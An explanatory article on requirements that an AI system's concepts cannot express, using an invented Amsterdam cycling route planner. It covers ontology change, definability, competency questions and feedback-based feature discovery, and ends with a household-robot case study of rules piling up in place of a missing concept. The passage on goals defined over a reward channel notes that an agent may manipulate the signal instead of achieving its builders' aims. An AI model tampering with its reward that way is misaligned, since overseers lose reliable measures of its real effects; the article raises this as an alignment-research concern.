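# When a required change cannot be expressed in an AI system's concepts

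## Concepts, requirements and the gap between them

An AI system that plans or makes decisions works from a description of its surroundings built from a limited set of concepts. A warehouse robot may have concepts for shelves, boxes and aisles; a credit-scoring program may have concepts for income, age and payment history. People state the system's goals, rules and rewards in the same concepts, because the system can't compute with any others. Sometimes they later want it to behave differently in a way that depends on something these concepts leave out. They can describe the change in plain English, but the part of the system that has to act on it lacks the concepts needed to represent it.

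In computer science, an ontology is an explicit description of what a system takes to exist. The word comes from philosophy, where it means the study of being. The definition most people cite is Tom Gruber's from 1993, an "explicit specification of a conceptualization", which he restates and defends in *Ontology (Definition)* (Gruber, 2009). A conceptualization consists of the things that someone presumes to exist in some area of interest and the relations among them. Critics objected that this definition covers everything from a glossary to a full logical theory. Gruber accepts the breadth, arguing that a database with one table and one column is still a database. He considers an ontology an engineering tool and judges it by whether people can use it to state facts and ask questions.

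### Vocabulary and axioms

A more formal definition makes it easier to say exactly what is missing when something is missing. Flouris, Manakanatas and colleagues (2007), in *Ontology change*, treat an ontology as a pair ⟨S, A⟩. S is the vocabulary, also called the signature: the names available for concepts and relations. A is a set of axioms, statements that constrain what the names can mean. (A finer version splits S into concepts, relations and individual instances. The pair is enough here.)

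Natalya Noy and Michel Klein's *Ontology Evolution* (2004) gives the example of an ontology of traffic connections in Amsterdam, with concepts such as road, cycle track, canal and bridge. Suppose a route planner for cyclists uses this ontology. The planner and the details below are invented for illustration.

- Its vocabulary S has the concepts Road, CycleTrack, Canal and Bridge, a relation *crosses* between bridges and canals, a relation *joins* that links each stretch of road, track or bridge to the junctions at its ends, and a length for each stretch.
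- Its axioms A include "every bridge crosses at least one canal" and "nothing is both a canal and a cycle track".

The axioms make "Bridge" more than a string of letters. They let a program that reads "the Magere Brug is a bridge" infer that a canal runs underneath. They also let it reject a map file that labels the same strip of ground as both water and cycle track.

Gruber compares this to the way a database rejects a row that breaks its rules. A database schema describes a database's tables and columns and the constraints on what they may hold. It is similar to an ontology but is not one. For example, the planner's map might be stored in a table where the Magere Brug has the key 4417, a number that helps the database find the row but corresponds to nothing in Amsterdam. An ontology is supposed to leave out such bookkeeping and describe only the domain. Gruber adds that a program can support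 an ontology at its interface without using the ontology's terms internally, so the planner might store the whole city as arrays of numbers. The ontology then governs what people can tell the planner and what they can ask it.

To choose among routes, the planner also computes two features. A feature is a measured property of a state that a program uses to work out a reward or a rule. The two features are the route's length in metres, d, and the number of those metres on roads without a cycle track, r. A utility function assigns each possible state a number that represents its desirability, and the planner's is U = −(d + 2r). A 3,000-metre route with 500 metres on such roads scores −4,000. A 3,300-metre detour that stays on cycle tracks scores −3,300, so the planner recommends the detour. Anything that changes neither d nor r leaves U unchanged.

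### A requirement the planner cannot hold

The people who run the planner now tell it not to send cyclists to a bridge that is about to open for a boat.

This is a requirement, a condition that people want the system's behaviour to meet. Jackson (1997) points out in *The meaning of requirements* that requirements concern the environment, the part of the world in which people will see and judge the machine's effects. The customer for a lift wants it to arrive when someone presses a button, and can say so without mentioning motors or sensors. Similarly, a cyclist can want to avoid waiting at a barrier without any reference to the planner's table of concepts. Gaps of this kind are common because nothing ensures that the system's concepts match what people want.

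Here the planner's concepts do not match the requirement. At ten past eight on Monday, a barge is 200 metres from the bridge and the bridge keeper is reaching for the controls. At the same time on Tuesday, the canal is empty. Both situations have the same description in the planner's vocabulary, with the same junctions and distances. Any rule written in that vocabulary must therefore give the same verdict on both mornings, whatever weights it puts on d and r, but the requirement calls for different verdicts.

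A requirement is expressible only if it can be stated *correctly* in the existing vocabulary. The planner's vocabulary allows the rule "avoid every bridge", which would keep cyclists away from opening bridges. But that is a different requirement, because it would also rule out most useful journeys in a city full of canals.

*Cognitive Schemas, Laws and Tasks* (2026) calls this condition "contextual insufficiency" and distinguishes it from two more familiar ways a task can be badly posed. A task is inconsistent if nothing satisfies its constraints, as when someone asks the planner for a route across a canal without using a bridge, but every available route uses one. It is underdetermined if several incompatible answers satisfy its constraints, as when two routes tie. Both faults are properties of the formal task, so a program can in principle find them by examining the task. Contextual insufficiency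 also depends on what people meant, which the formal task does not contain, so a planner running on "avoid every bridge" would raise no error.

### Naming something new

The obvious repair is to add a word, but how much that achieves depends on grounding, the link between a concept's name and the states or data to which it applies. Jackson grounds terms with designations, each of which pairs a formal term with an informal rule for recognising what it stands for. The rule must be precise. For example, "x is the genetic mother of y" is better than "x is the mother of y", which leaves open whether stepmothers count. Some everyday words are too ambiguous to designate, even if they sound like natural basic terms. In an airline system, "flight" leaves open whether a cancelled flight is a flight, and whether two planes can fly one flight in two legs. Jackson would leave it out of the basic terms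 and define a "trip" from things that people can reliably observe: a plane, a take-off and the next landing of the same plane.

"Opening" is ambiguous in the same way. An opening could begin when the warning light turns red, when the barriers come down or when the deck starts to lift. Cyclists care about the barriers, so a reasonable designation is that *Opening(b, t)* holds if, at time t, the barriers of bridge b are shut to let a boat through.

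This adds something that no definition could. Jackson illustrates the difference with an inventory system that records every movement of widgets in and out of a warehouse. Its designers can define the *expected stock* as the sum of all movements so far, and the new term is only a convenience, because any sentence that uses it can be translated back into sentences about movements. The *actual stock*, the number of widgets on the shelves, is a separate observable fact and needs its own designation. With that designation, the designers can say something they could not state before, that the actual and expected stock agree and nobody is stealing widgets. In the planner, *opening* is like the actual stock, while "bridge on the way from junction 12 to junction 15" is like the expected stock, because the existing terms can already express it, though at length.

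With *Opening* added, "about to open" can be given an ordinary definition: bridge b is about to open at time t if an opening of b begins within the next ten minutes. The requirement can now be expressed, but the planner still cannot obey it because it has no information about when a bridge is going to open.

Jackson gives an example of that situation too. A customer wants the lift to cancel a passenger's floor request if the passenger gets out early. This requirement is easy to formalise, but no controller can satisfy it with conventional lift equipment, because the signals it shares with the lift don't identify who pressed which button or who got out. The remedy is new equipment. For the planner, it would be a data feed from the bridge keepers or a good enough way of predicting openings from boat traffic. Missing words and missing information often occur together, but it is useful to distinguish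 them because adding a word takes an afternoon, while the data feed may need an agreement with the city.

### Three causes of change

Noy and Klein explain why vocabularies fall behind using Gruber's definition of an ontology as a specification of a conceptualization of a domain. They argue that a change in the domain, the conceptualization or the specification can force a change in the ontology.

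The domain can change after the ontology is written. For example, Amsterdam might introduce a new type of street where cars may drive but cyclists have priority. Neither "road" nor "cycle track" would describe it well.

Noy and Klein use Amsterdam to illustrate how a conceptualization can change while the city stays the same. For cyclists, a bridge is a way across a canal. If the ontology must also serve boats, the same bridge becomes an obstacle that delays them.

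The specification language can also change, as when engineers translate the ontology into OWL, the standard language for ontologies on the web. OWL has several variants that differ in what they can express, so an axiom from the old language may have no exact counterpart in the new one.

The new instruction to the planner belongs under conceptualization. Amsterdam's bridges opened for boats long before route planners existed, but someone now wants the planner to account for it. A planner built for cyclists therefore has to include part of how boaters see the city. Flouris and colleagues list more reasons for change than Noy and Klein do, among them a design flaw in the original, a contradiction, a change in another ontology on which this one depends, and a change in users' needs. The planner's case fits the last of these, though it could also be called a design flaw. The diagnosis affects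 whether old data is still complete. If a new type of street appears in June, the planner's records from May are still complete, but if bridge openings mattered all along, every past record lacks them and relabelling the old data cannot recover them.

### Changed requirements and changed models

So far, people's demands have changed while the planner's model of the city has stayed the same. The gap can also arise when only the model changes.

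*A formal theory on problem space as a semantic world model* (2026) states as a corollary that a representation that suffices for reasoning about one set of desired outcomes may not suffice once someone adds another. The conditions for sufficiency must hold for each outcome separately, so meeting them for the old outcomes does not guarantee meeting them for the new one. Some new requirements do fit the old representation. For example, the planner's existing vocabulary could have expressed a requirement to avoid bridges longer than 50 metres. The gap can remain even when another part of the system understands English. Wang (2026), in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, describes a household robot whose coding agents could read the instruction "the top shelf", but whose perception software could find shelves without being able to tell which one was the top.

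Now suppose engineers replace the planner's hand-made map with a model learned from millions of location traces. The new model predicts travel times better, but its states are long lists of numbers, none of them labelled "road" or "cycle track". The utility function −(d + 2r) needs r, the metres ridden on roads without a cycle track, and the new model does not supply it. Nobody has changed their mind about what a good route is, but the old goal refers to things that the new model does not identify.

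In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) named this situation an ontological crisis. De Blanc's example is an agent that must keep a region of space at a certain temperature and whose model is classical physics, where temperature depends on the movement of atoms. If a quantum model replaces it, atoms are no longer fundamental or even clearly defined objects, and it is no longer obvious how to score any state. Wei Dai gives a simpler example in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*. A robot collects spare change around its owner's house, using a model made of everyday objects with shapes and colours. A prankster "upgrades" the model to modern particle physics. The utility function takes a list of household objects as input, so when it receives something else, the robot's controlling program crashes.

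A function that kept returning numbers for the wrong things would be harder to catch than one that crashed. Dai alludes to the worry that real AI systems in such a crisis might do something worse than stop.

Designers could avoid this problem by defining the agent's goal over its inputs rather than over the world, since its possible inputs stay the same however its model changes. Marcus Hutter did this for the theoretical agent AIXI, which maximises the values arriving on a reward channel. Under this approach, the planner would maximise the star ratings that riders give. De Blanc reasonably finds this unsatisfactory. Builders care about what happens in the world, a reward signal is only a proxy for that, and manipulating the signal may be easier for the agent than achieving what they want.

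When a requirement changes, people need new concepts to express it, whereas when the model changes, they need to restate an old requirement in the new model's concepts. Fixing the first kind of gap also creates a mild case of the second. Once the planner has the concept *Opening*, the single state "the route goes over bridge b" splits into two, one with the barriers up and the road open, the other with the barriers down and the road closed. The old utility function assigned both the same number. The owners can keep that number for the open road and say what they want for the closed one. De Blanc's agent cannot rely on this kind of repair, because its new model may not contain the old states in any recognisable form.

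### Two literatures

Research on these two situations developed separately. The older research comes from databases and ontology engineering. AI researchers borrowed the word "ontology" from philosophy, and by the 1980s they were using it for both a theory of a modelled world and a component of a knowledge-based program. In the early 1990s, an effort to make such programs interoperable turned the ontology into a standard layer and produced Gruber's definition. The Semantic Web, a project to publish machine-processable data on the web, then produced many interdependent ontologies with no central owner. In 2007, Flouris and colleagues counted ten subfields of ontology change, including ontology evolution, in a survey meant to sort out the field's muddled terms. Much of this work concerns which change operations to allow and how to keep dependent programs compatible.

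The other line belongs to agent foundations, the theoretical study of how an idealised agent should reason and pursue goals. Researchers in the field hope it will help people build AI systems that do what their builders intend. De Blanc's 2011 paper, written at the Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), sketched a method for translating a utility function between two small models. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), from the same institute, listed the more general problem as open and called it ontology identification. The problem is how to take goals stated in one ontology and locate that ontology's objects inside a given model of the world. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proved conditions under which a concept in one agent's model can always be recovered from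 another agent's model of the same observations.

The two lines of research differ most in who can read the ontology. An ontology engineer usually has both versions, written in a language designed for people, and can ask a colleague what "bridge" was supposed to mean. De Blanc points out that programmers can assign utilities by hand only to an ontology they understand, and that they may not understand one an agent has learned from experience.

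## How to tell that a requirement cannot be expressed

If two possible states of the world have the same description in a system's vocabulary but only one of them meets the requirement, no rule in that vocabulary can state the requirement. The barge on Monday and the empty canal on Tuesday are an example.

Here are three mornings at ten past eight. The planner's description of each consists of the three middle columns.

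| Morning | Bridge on the route | d (metres) | r (metres) | On the canal | May the planner recommend the route? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | b | 3,300 | 0 | Barge 200 m from bridge b | No |
| Tuesday | b | 3,300 | 0 | Nothing | Yes |
| Wednesday | c | 3,000 | 500 | Barge 200 m from bridge b | Yes |

Monday and Tuesday have the same values in every column the planner can read. The rule "avoid bridge b" is wrong for Tuesday, and "allow every route" is wrong for Monday. Wednesday can be handled separately because it differs from them in at least one of those columns.

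The unavoidable error rate depends on how often each of the two kinds of state occurs. If bridge b is about to open on 10% of mornings, always allowing the bridge is wrong 10% of the time and always forbidding it is wrong 90% of the time. No rule the planner can express has an error rate below 10%, which is low enough for the owners to mistake it for ordinary error.

Adding the date to the vocabulary would distinguish Monday from Tuesday, but it wouldn't help. The test covers possible states as well as recorded ones, and the barge could have stayed at its mooring that same Monday. With dates, an engineer could write a list of past openings that reproduces every recorded verdict but predicts nothing about next week.

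### Four kinds of gap

If no such pair of states exists, some function takes each description to the right verdict, but people may still be unable to write it down. It therefore helps to distinguish four situations, which need different repairs.

When the vocabulary does not determine the requirement, as with bridge b, the planner needs a new concept and a source of data for that concept.

**The vocabulary determines which cases meet the requirement, but the language cannot express the rule.** Suppose the owners want to recommend junctions from which a cyclist can ride a loop of exactly four one-way stretches. The map determines which junctions qualify. But many ontology languages are description logics, which define a concept by the properties of a thing and of the things reached through its relations. A basic description logic can express that a path of four stretches leaves a junction,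 but not that the path ends at the same junction. *Separating Data Examples by Description Logic Concepts with Restricted Signatures* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2021) gives an abstract version of this example. The owners need a more expressive query language, which can easily express the rule, but they don't need new data.

**The rule exists but is impractically long.** The owners might want the planner to avoid steep bridges. The planner has no concept of steepness, but it can identify each bridge by the junctions at its ends, so somebody could list all the steep ones. The list would need updating whenever the city built another steep bridge or flattened an old one. With a concept of steepness, the rule would be a single condition.

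**The system stores the information but has no name for it.** Suppose the planner's map supplier also sends the live position of every barrier, and the import program stores it in a field that the ontology leaves out. Engineers can detect this by running the same-description test twice, once on the descriptions and once on everything the system stores. If only the descriptions fail, they need to name the field. Naming the information can be much harder in a learned model, because it may be spread over thousands of unlabelled numbers.

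### Definability and separability

Logicians have long studied when some words in a theory fix the meaning of another. Let T be a set of axioms written in a vocabulary Σ plus one more word, P. A model of T is any arrangement of objects, properties and relations in which all the axioms hold.

- P is *explicitly definable* from Σ if there is a formula φ(x), using only words from Σ, such that P(x) and φ(x) apply to exactly the same objects in every model of T.
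- P is *implicitly definable* from Σ if any two models of T that have the same objects and agree on every word in Σ also agree on P.

For example, suppose T states that every bridge is either fixed or movable but not both, and that only bridges are movable. Then "movable" is implicitly definable from "bridge" and "fixed", and its explicit definition is "a bridge that is not fixed". "Opening" is not definable from the planner's words, because two models can agree on every road, canal and bridge while the barriers of bridge b are shut in only one of them. Logicians call this way of proving undefinability Padoa's method, and it is the same-description test applied to models.

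A word that has an explicit definition is also implicitly definable. Evert Beth proved the converse for first-order logic in 1953. So if engineers can write rules in full first-order logic, anything the vocabulary determines can be defined in it, although the definition may be very long. Ontology languages are usually weaker, because their designers want programs to reason with them reliably. In description logics with nominals, which are names for individual things such as the Magere Brug, a word can be implicitly definable but have no explicit definition.

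Engineers often have examples of where the missing word should and shouldn't apply, but no theory of it. Jung and colleagues study whether a formula can separate the positive examples from the negative ones. They start with a knowledge base K (an ontology and a database of facts), the two sets of examples and a restricted vocabulary Σ. K entails a statement if the statement holds in every model of K. A formula φ over Σ *weakly* separates the examples if K entails that φ holds for every positive example and doesn't entail that it holds for any negative one. It *strongly* separates them if K also entails that φ is false for every negative example.

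The vocabulary is restricted because some separations are unwelcome. In one example, an online bookshop wants to describe the books a customer likes by genre or language, but not by the author's age or gender.

One of their small examples, recast for the planner, has an ontology with the axiom "a quiet bridge leads only to cycle tracks". The database records that bridge a is quiet and that bridge e is made of iron. Σ contains only "leads to" and "cycle track". The concept "leads only to cycle tracks" weakly separates a from e, because K entails it for a and leaves it undecided for e. No concept over Σ separates them strongly, because e might also lead only to cycle tracks. A rule that must reject e with certainty needs strong separation. A new word would not help, because what is missing is a fact about e.

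Jung and colleagues also define "the same description" more exactly for these languages. Two objects are *bisimilar* over Σ if they have the same Σ-properties and every step along a Σ-relation from either object can be matched by a step along the same relation from the other, so that the two steps lead to bisimilar objects. Under mild conditions, two objects satisfy the same concepts over Σ exactly when they are bisimilar. To show that weak separation is possible, one therefore looks for a model of K in which the negative example is not bisimilar to any positive example in any model.

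A new word can help with separation even if it has no assigned meaning. In the four-stretch loop, suppose A is a new label. The concept "if this junction has label A, then some junction four stretches away has label A" holds for any junction on the loop, however the labels are assigned, because four stretches lead back to the start. If K does not place a junction on such a loop, we can give it label A and leave every junction four stretches away unlabelled, which makes the concept false of it. The concept therefore weakly separates the two junctions. Jung and colleagues call separation with such helper words *projective*.

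They also worked out how hard it is to decide whether a separating formula exists. In the table, n is the size of the input. Exp means the worst-case time grows roughly like 2 to the power n, 2Exp adds a second exponential, and 3Exp adds a third. NExp lies between Exp and 2Exp. ALC is a basic description logic, ALCI adds inverse relations, and ALCO adds nominals. The guarded fragment is a larger part of first-order logic. The weak columns allow helper words.

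| Language | Weak, full vocabulary | Weak, restricted vocabulary | Strong, full vocabulary | Strong, restricted vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALC, ALCI | NExp | 2Exp | Exp | 2Exp |
| ALCO | Open in 2021 | 3Exp | Open in 2021 | 2Exp |
| Guarded fragment | 2Exp | Undecidable | 2Exp | 3Exp |

"Undecidable" means that no program can answer the question correctly for every input. Restricting the vocabulary makes the problem harder in every row where both results are known. The weak version is closely related to checking whether an addition to an ontology is a conservative extension, meaning that it yields no new conclusions in the old vocabulary. Much of the difficulty comes from this check.

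If engineers accept any first-order formula as the separator, the complexity of the strong version drops to Exp for these description logics, and existing theorem provers can compute the formula. However, the formula may be hard to read and may not fit the language the system needs for its rules.

Separating concepts can also be extremely long. For ALCO, Jung and colleagues build pairs of ontologies whose size grows only polynomially with a number n, but any concept that reveals the difference between them has to describe a binary tree of depth 2^(2^(2^n)). At n = 2, the depth is 65,536 and the number of leaves has almost 20,000 digits. These examples show that a separating concept can exist but be too long to be useful. They are worst cases constructed to prove a lower bound, so they don't show that ordinary ontologies behave this way.

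### Competency questions

Ontology engineers have a more practical test, the competency question, which is a question that an ontology must be able to answer. Michael Grüninger and Mark Fox introduced the idea in the 1990s as a way of stating requirements. An engineer starts with a question in everyday language, such as "Which bridges have an opening in the next ten minutes?", and restates it formally using the ontology's terms and axioms. If that is impossible, the engineer has found a gap in the ontology before anyone has written a rule.

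Ren, Parvizi and colleagues (2014), in *Towards Competency Question-driven Ontology Authoring*, automated part of this test. They used the linguistic idea of a presupposition, something that must hold for a question to make sense. "Have you stopped feeding your dog?" presupposes a dog. "Which processes implement an algorithm?" gives three checks:

1. The terms "process", "implements" and "algorithm" occur in the ontology.
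2. The axioms allow a process that implements an algorithm.
3. The axioms allow a process that does not.

The planner fails the corresponding checks for bridge openings because it has no word for an opening. The third check would catch a careless repair. For example, an engineer might try to keep cyclists off bridges by adding the axiom "every bridge has an opening in the next ten minutes", which would make it impossible for a bridge not to have an opening in that time. The checks detect missing words and some bad axioms, but they can't detect missing grounding, because an engineer could add the missing words with no data behind them and still pass all three.

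Ren and colleagues collected 168 questions from a software ontology project and from tutorials that used an ontology of pizzas, and kept 145. They discarded duplicates, incomplete sentences and a few questions that no ontology of this type could answer. One of the unanswerable questions was "How can I get problems fixed?" The answer is a procedure with conditions and actions, whereas an ontology mainly describes static facts, so adding vocabulary would not be enough to answer it.

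A larger collection yielded proportionally fewer formal queries. *Competency Questions and SPARQL-OWL Queries Dataset and Analysis* (Wiśniewski, Potoniec and colleagues, 2018) gathered 234 questions for five ontologies and produced 131 queries. It also describes a question from a data-mining ontology about which methods would give the best results on a given dataset. If that can be any dataset, someone has to run experiments to find the answer. In such cases the ontology has the terms for the question, but its facts neither contain nor imply the answer.

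An engineer who searches an ontology only for a question's own words can also conclude wrongly that the question can't be translated. Wiśniewski and colleagues give the example "Which software tool created this data?" The software ontology has no relation called "created", but its relation "has specified data output" serves the purpose. Ontologies can also represent the same fact in different ways, for example with "thick" as a property of bread or as a value on a thickness scale.

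A requirement can also seem expressible because someone has reworded it to fit the ontology. In *Use of Competency Questions in Ontology Engineering*, Monfardini, Salamon and Barcellos surveyed 63 ontology engineers in 2023, most of whom worked in academia. About 90% used competency questions to specify requirements, and 68% used them for verification and testing. But 71% began with the users' terminology and later revised the questions to bring them closer to the ontology's concepts. This is sensible when the ontology has the same concept under another name, but when the concept is missing, the revision can turn "bridges about to open" into "bridges". The test then passes because the requirement has changed. Keeping the original wording beside the formal query would make such changes easier to notice.

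### Corrections that no setting of the features explains

Competency questions work only if someone thinks to ask the right one, but people's behaviour can reveal a gap that nobody anticipated. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot arm that learns what people want by watching them guide it or push it. Most such methods assume that some weighting of the robot's features is correct and look for the best one. The method in this paper also estimates whether any weighting is good enough.

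Let x be a path of the arm, Φ(x) the list of its feature values and θ a list of weights, so that the path's cost is θ·Φ(x). The model for demonstrations is

P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β θ·Φ(x)) / Σ exp(−β θ·Φ(x′)),

where the sum runs over the alternative paths x′. (The exact version has an integral, which the researchers approximate with 1,500 sampled paths.) The number β measures how closely the person's choices follow the cost. At β = 0 every path is equally likely, and as β grows, the person almost always picks the cheapest path. Other methods fix β in advance. Here the robot starts with a probability for each combination of θ and β and updates it by Bayes' rule after each demonstration. If the most probable β is below a threshold for every θ, the robot can raise a flag. The weights must have a fixed length for this to work, because doubling θ and halving β would leave the formula unchanged.

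If the weights are fixed so that a route's cost is d + 2r, the planner's two routes cost 3,300 and 4,000. If riders take the cheaper one nine times out of ten, the best estimate of β is (ln 9)/700, or about 0.003. If they avoid bridge b whenever it is about to open and so split evenly between the routes, the best estimate is zero. However, if the weight on r can vary, a value of 0.6 makes both routes cost 3,300 and explains the even split at any β. One pair of routes therefore can't rule out that the riders are indifferent between them, though a second pair with different values of d and r might.

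In the demonstration study, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's features were the efficiency of the motion, the distance from the table and the distance from the laptop.

- When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. A good single demonstration put β near 100, but pooling all 12 brought it down to about 1 because two had passed too close to the laptop.
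- When people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, it assigned low β to every weighting. This is the result the researchers wanted.
- From a different starting position, some people who were avoiding their bodies also happened to steer clear of the laptop. For these demonstrations the robot was confident that they cared about the laptop.
- When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, single demonstrations looked noisy even though the robot had the right feature. The formula favoured dropping to table height at once, while people lowered the cup gradually. Pooling all 12 demonstrations recovered the right weights.

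The method can miss a gap if an existing feature varies with the missing one. It can also suggest a gap where none exists, if people interpret a feature differently from how the formula defines it.

For corrections during a task, the researchers needed a faster way to estimate β, so they compared the person's push with the smallest push that would have changed the robot's feature values by the same amount. A much larger push suggests that the person was trying to change something else. For example, someone who twists the cup upright may also move it slightly towards the table, but a small downward push would have been enough to do that. In recordings from another 12 people, β was significantly higher when the robot had the relevant feature (p = 0.0017).

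A user study with 12 participants then compared a robot that learned from every push with a cautious version that learned less from pushes it could not explain. On tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature, the cautious version came significantly closer to the desired feature values (p = 0.001). Where the robot had the feature, the two versions did not differ significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the cautious version. The main benefit is that the robot stops drawing wrong conclusions. It still doesn't learn to hold the cup upright, because teaching it the missing feature is a separate task.

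The cautious version also needed calibration. The researchers had told earlier participants what to correct, so they knew which pushes the robot's features could explain and which they could not. That let them measure the typical β for each kind. A household robot would not have such labels for every feature its owner might care about.

### Feedback that looks inconsistent

In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) look for states in which a person's approvals and refusals seem random. For example, a delivery robot represents only that a door is closed, and its supervisor approves half of its attempts to open closed doors and refuses the rest. The supervisor approves light doors and refuses heavy ones, so the robot can predict every answer once it also represents the door's size.

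The method divides the available features into active ones, which the robot uses for planning, and inactive ones, which its sensors or other sources provide but its planner ignores. A state is *indiscriminate* if, for some action, no feedback signal has a predicted probability above 1 − δ. The designers choose δ to allow for some human error. The robot then does the following:

1. It picks an indiscriminate state with enough recorded feedback.
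2. It looks for inactive features that correlate with the feedback there.
3. It trains a new predictor of the person's feedback with the best candidate added.
4. It keeps the feature if predictions improve by a set margin on data held back from training, and if no other state becomes indiscriminate.

The researchers tested this with a robot on a simulated campus and a simulated supervisor whose signals were random 5% of the time. At first, the robot considered only the traffic at a crosswalk and whether a door was open. The supervisor also considered visibility at crosswalks, the size of doors and whether they opened by pushing or pulling. The simulation also included misleading features, such as door colour, which matched door size perfectly in one building.

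With varied delivery routes, the robot found the right features and chose the best level of autonomy in nearly 100% of states. A robot with fixed features improved by only a few percentage points. When the first robot repeated a single route, it never found the missing crosswalk feature, because it always used the same crosswalk and its feedback did not vary enough to show which feature mattered.

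Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2022), in *Competence-Aware Systems*, applied a revised method to simulated self-driving cars. One simulated passenger took over when another vehicle was waiting behind. The car could detect that vehicle, but its planner ignored this information because it did not affect whether a manoeuvre would succeed. Without refinement, which adds such ignored features, the car learned to hand over control in many situations it could have managed. In an obstacle-passing task, the car with refinement chose the right level of autonomy in all or nearly all visited states after fewer than 50 feedback signals. In the navigation task, it added only features that the simulated passengers used.

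The supervisors and passengers in both papers were programs that behaved consistently, and so were easier to handle than real people. *Experience-based Refinement of Task Planning Knowledge in Autonomous Robots* (2025) later reported a physical robot that revises its symbolic planning knowledge based on its experience of carrying out actions.

Given enough feedback in every state, the method is guaranteed to leave no indiscriminate states. It requires the robot to already have every feature that the person uses, so it suits cases where the information is in the system but the planner cannot access it. If the planner has no data on boats, searching its stored features will not reveal a reliable sign of the barge.

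### Noise or a missing concept

The 2022 method checks whether ordinary human error could explain the feedback. For each possible true answer, it computes the probability of the recorded answers, assuming the person gives the true answer at a known rate. If that probability is very low for every candidate, the state is suspicious. Suppose a supervisor gives the intended answer 95% of the time and has responded to 30 attempts at a closed door. If the intended answer is always "approve", the probability of 3 refusals and 27 approvals is about 13%, so error is a reasonable explanation. The probability of 15 refusals and 15 approvals is about two in a trillion, whichever answer is intended.

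This calculation relies on knowing how often the supervisor errs. If riders avoid bridge b on 10% of mornings, they may be choosing at random 10% of the time, or barges may be arriving on 10% of mornings. The planner's records fit both explanations equally well, and more records of the same kind won't help, because both predict the same frequencies. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method similarly can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose. They add that a richer set of features makes detection harder, because some weighting is more likely to fit any single input, and that the remedy is more varied data.

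Engineers can learn more by showing a rider the same recorded scene twice. If the rider gives the same answer both times but different answers to two scenes that share a description, a difference between the scenes probably explains why. Engineers can also compare two riders on the same mornings. If each rider avoids the bridge on 10% of mornings, both will avoid it on 1% of mornings if their choices are independent, but on 10% if both are reacting to barges. Agreement that frequent shows that the riders have a common reason, though it could be something other than a barge, such as ice on the bridge.

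## What happens when the change is made in the existing concepts anyway

Engineers who miss a gap in the vocabulary, or who see it but have no time to fill it, are likely to write the closest rule they can express in the existing concepts. Suppose the route planner can use the time of day, and its engineers notice that bridge b often opens at about ten past eight. They forbid the bridge from eight until half past. Then they add an exception for Sundays, when few barges run, and another for days when the canal is frozen. The rules fit the openings the engineers know about, but none of them refers to boats, so they all fail when a barge leaves an hour late.

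### A robot that could not find the top shelf

Wang's household robot, which worked in a kitchen simulator called RoboCasa, is an extreme example of this. Its target task was to clear the top shelf of a fridge and then move mustard and mayonnaise there from the counter, which takes roughly fifteen steps.

Three AI agents, all OpenAI GPT models, wrote and maintained the robot's software. One wrote the program for the whole task. The program called skills, such as finding an object or grasping it, and the skills called outside models for vision and motion planning. A second agent, the proposer, rewrote skills that had failed. It received camera images of the failed step and a diagnosis from an evaluator with access to the simulator's true state. If the proposer decided that no code would help, it could have the third agent find and install another model. People could repair the evaluator and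 the tests but could not write robot code.

Before accepting a change, the system normally replayed the recorded failure with the new code, then compared the old and new code on fresh scenes and on a task the proposer never saw. In 123 rounds over several weeks, it accepted 57 changes, 51 of them to perception. The robot failed the fridge task in all 486 completed attempts. It also failed all 256 attempts at a simpler cabinet task. It succeeded at a sink task in 14 of 230 attempts, but in nine of those an intermediate step had failed, and according to Wang, most of the successes occurred because the object happened to fall into the sink.

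In the fridge attempts, the most common first failure was in finding a region such as "the top shelf". One of the robot's vision models, SAM 3, outlines whatever matches a short noun phrase, so it could outline shelves but could not identify the top one. Another, Florence-2, accepts longer descriptions, but when the description included a relation like this one, it returned a blurred area covering several shelves.

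In the existing concepts, the top shelf is the shelf with no other shelf above it. But when the fridge door was open and the robot stood beside it, the camera could see the things on the top shelf but not the shelf itself. The robot therefore typically chose the shelf below, which was the highest one visible.

The proposer wrote geometric rules about recesses, edges and thin neighbouring regions, each with an adjustable threshold. The region-finding skill grew to 3,056 lines of code with 33 thresholds, and it relied on an object finder with 48 more. The system had recorded two scenes for one version of the failure. The proposer made 27 attempts to fix it, and every attempt fixed the same scene and left the other broken. The items on the top shelf covered about 45 pixels in the scene that the rules always fixed and about 3,000 in the one they never fixed, so poor visibility does not explain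 the difference.

A fix in round 36 passed every test and worked for a while, but the problem returned when the task programs and the robot's viewpoints changed. In the last twenty rounds, the robot failed to find the shelf every time in three of the four fridge scenes, and it failed at the grasp in the fourth.

### Semantic displacement

Wang calls this pattern semantic displacement, in which a system lacks a concept and its programmers write more and more procedural rules to imitate it on known cases. Better programmers would only write the rules faster. The rules fit the recorded scenes and pass tests built from them, but fail when conditions change. The code keeps growing because programmers add a rule after each new failure and never remove any.

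The proposer was a model that could look at pictures, and such models can tell which shelf is on top. But it could influence the robot only through code, which did not give the robot that ability. When Wang gave recorded camera views to Qwen2.5-VL, a small vision-language model (one that takes images and text together), the model located "the top shelf" and "the shelf below" correctly in all four views, taking about a second per query. Four views are enough to show that the model can do this, but too few to show how reliably.

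Three conditions must hold, on Wang's account, before a change can improve such a robot:

- *Representability*: the failure appears in the evidence with its real cause.
- *Expressibility*: a fix exists among the things the agent can change. (In this sense it is a property of fixes, not of requirements.)
- *Resolvability*: the test can tell a better change from a worse one.

In the top-shelf case, representability held only after people repaired the evaluator, which had failed to match "refrigerator" with "fridge" and had accepted an answer on the front lip of the lower shelf. Expressibility failed because changing the code did not change what the vision models could distinguish. Resolvability failed because the replay test required a 60% success rate on recorded scenes. There were only two scenes, so a change that fixed one of them scored 50% and could not pass.

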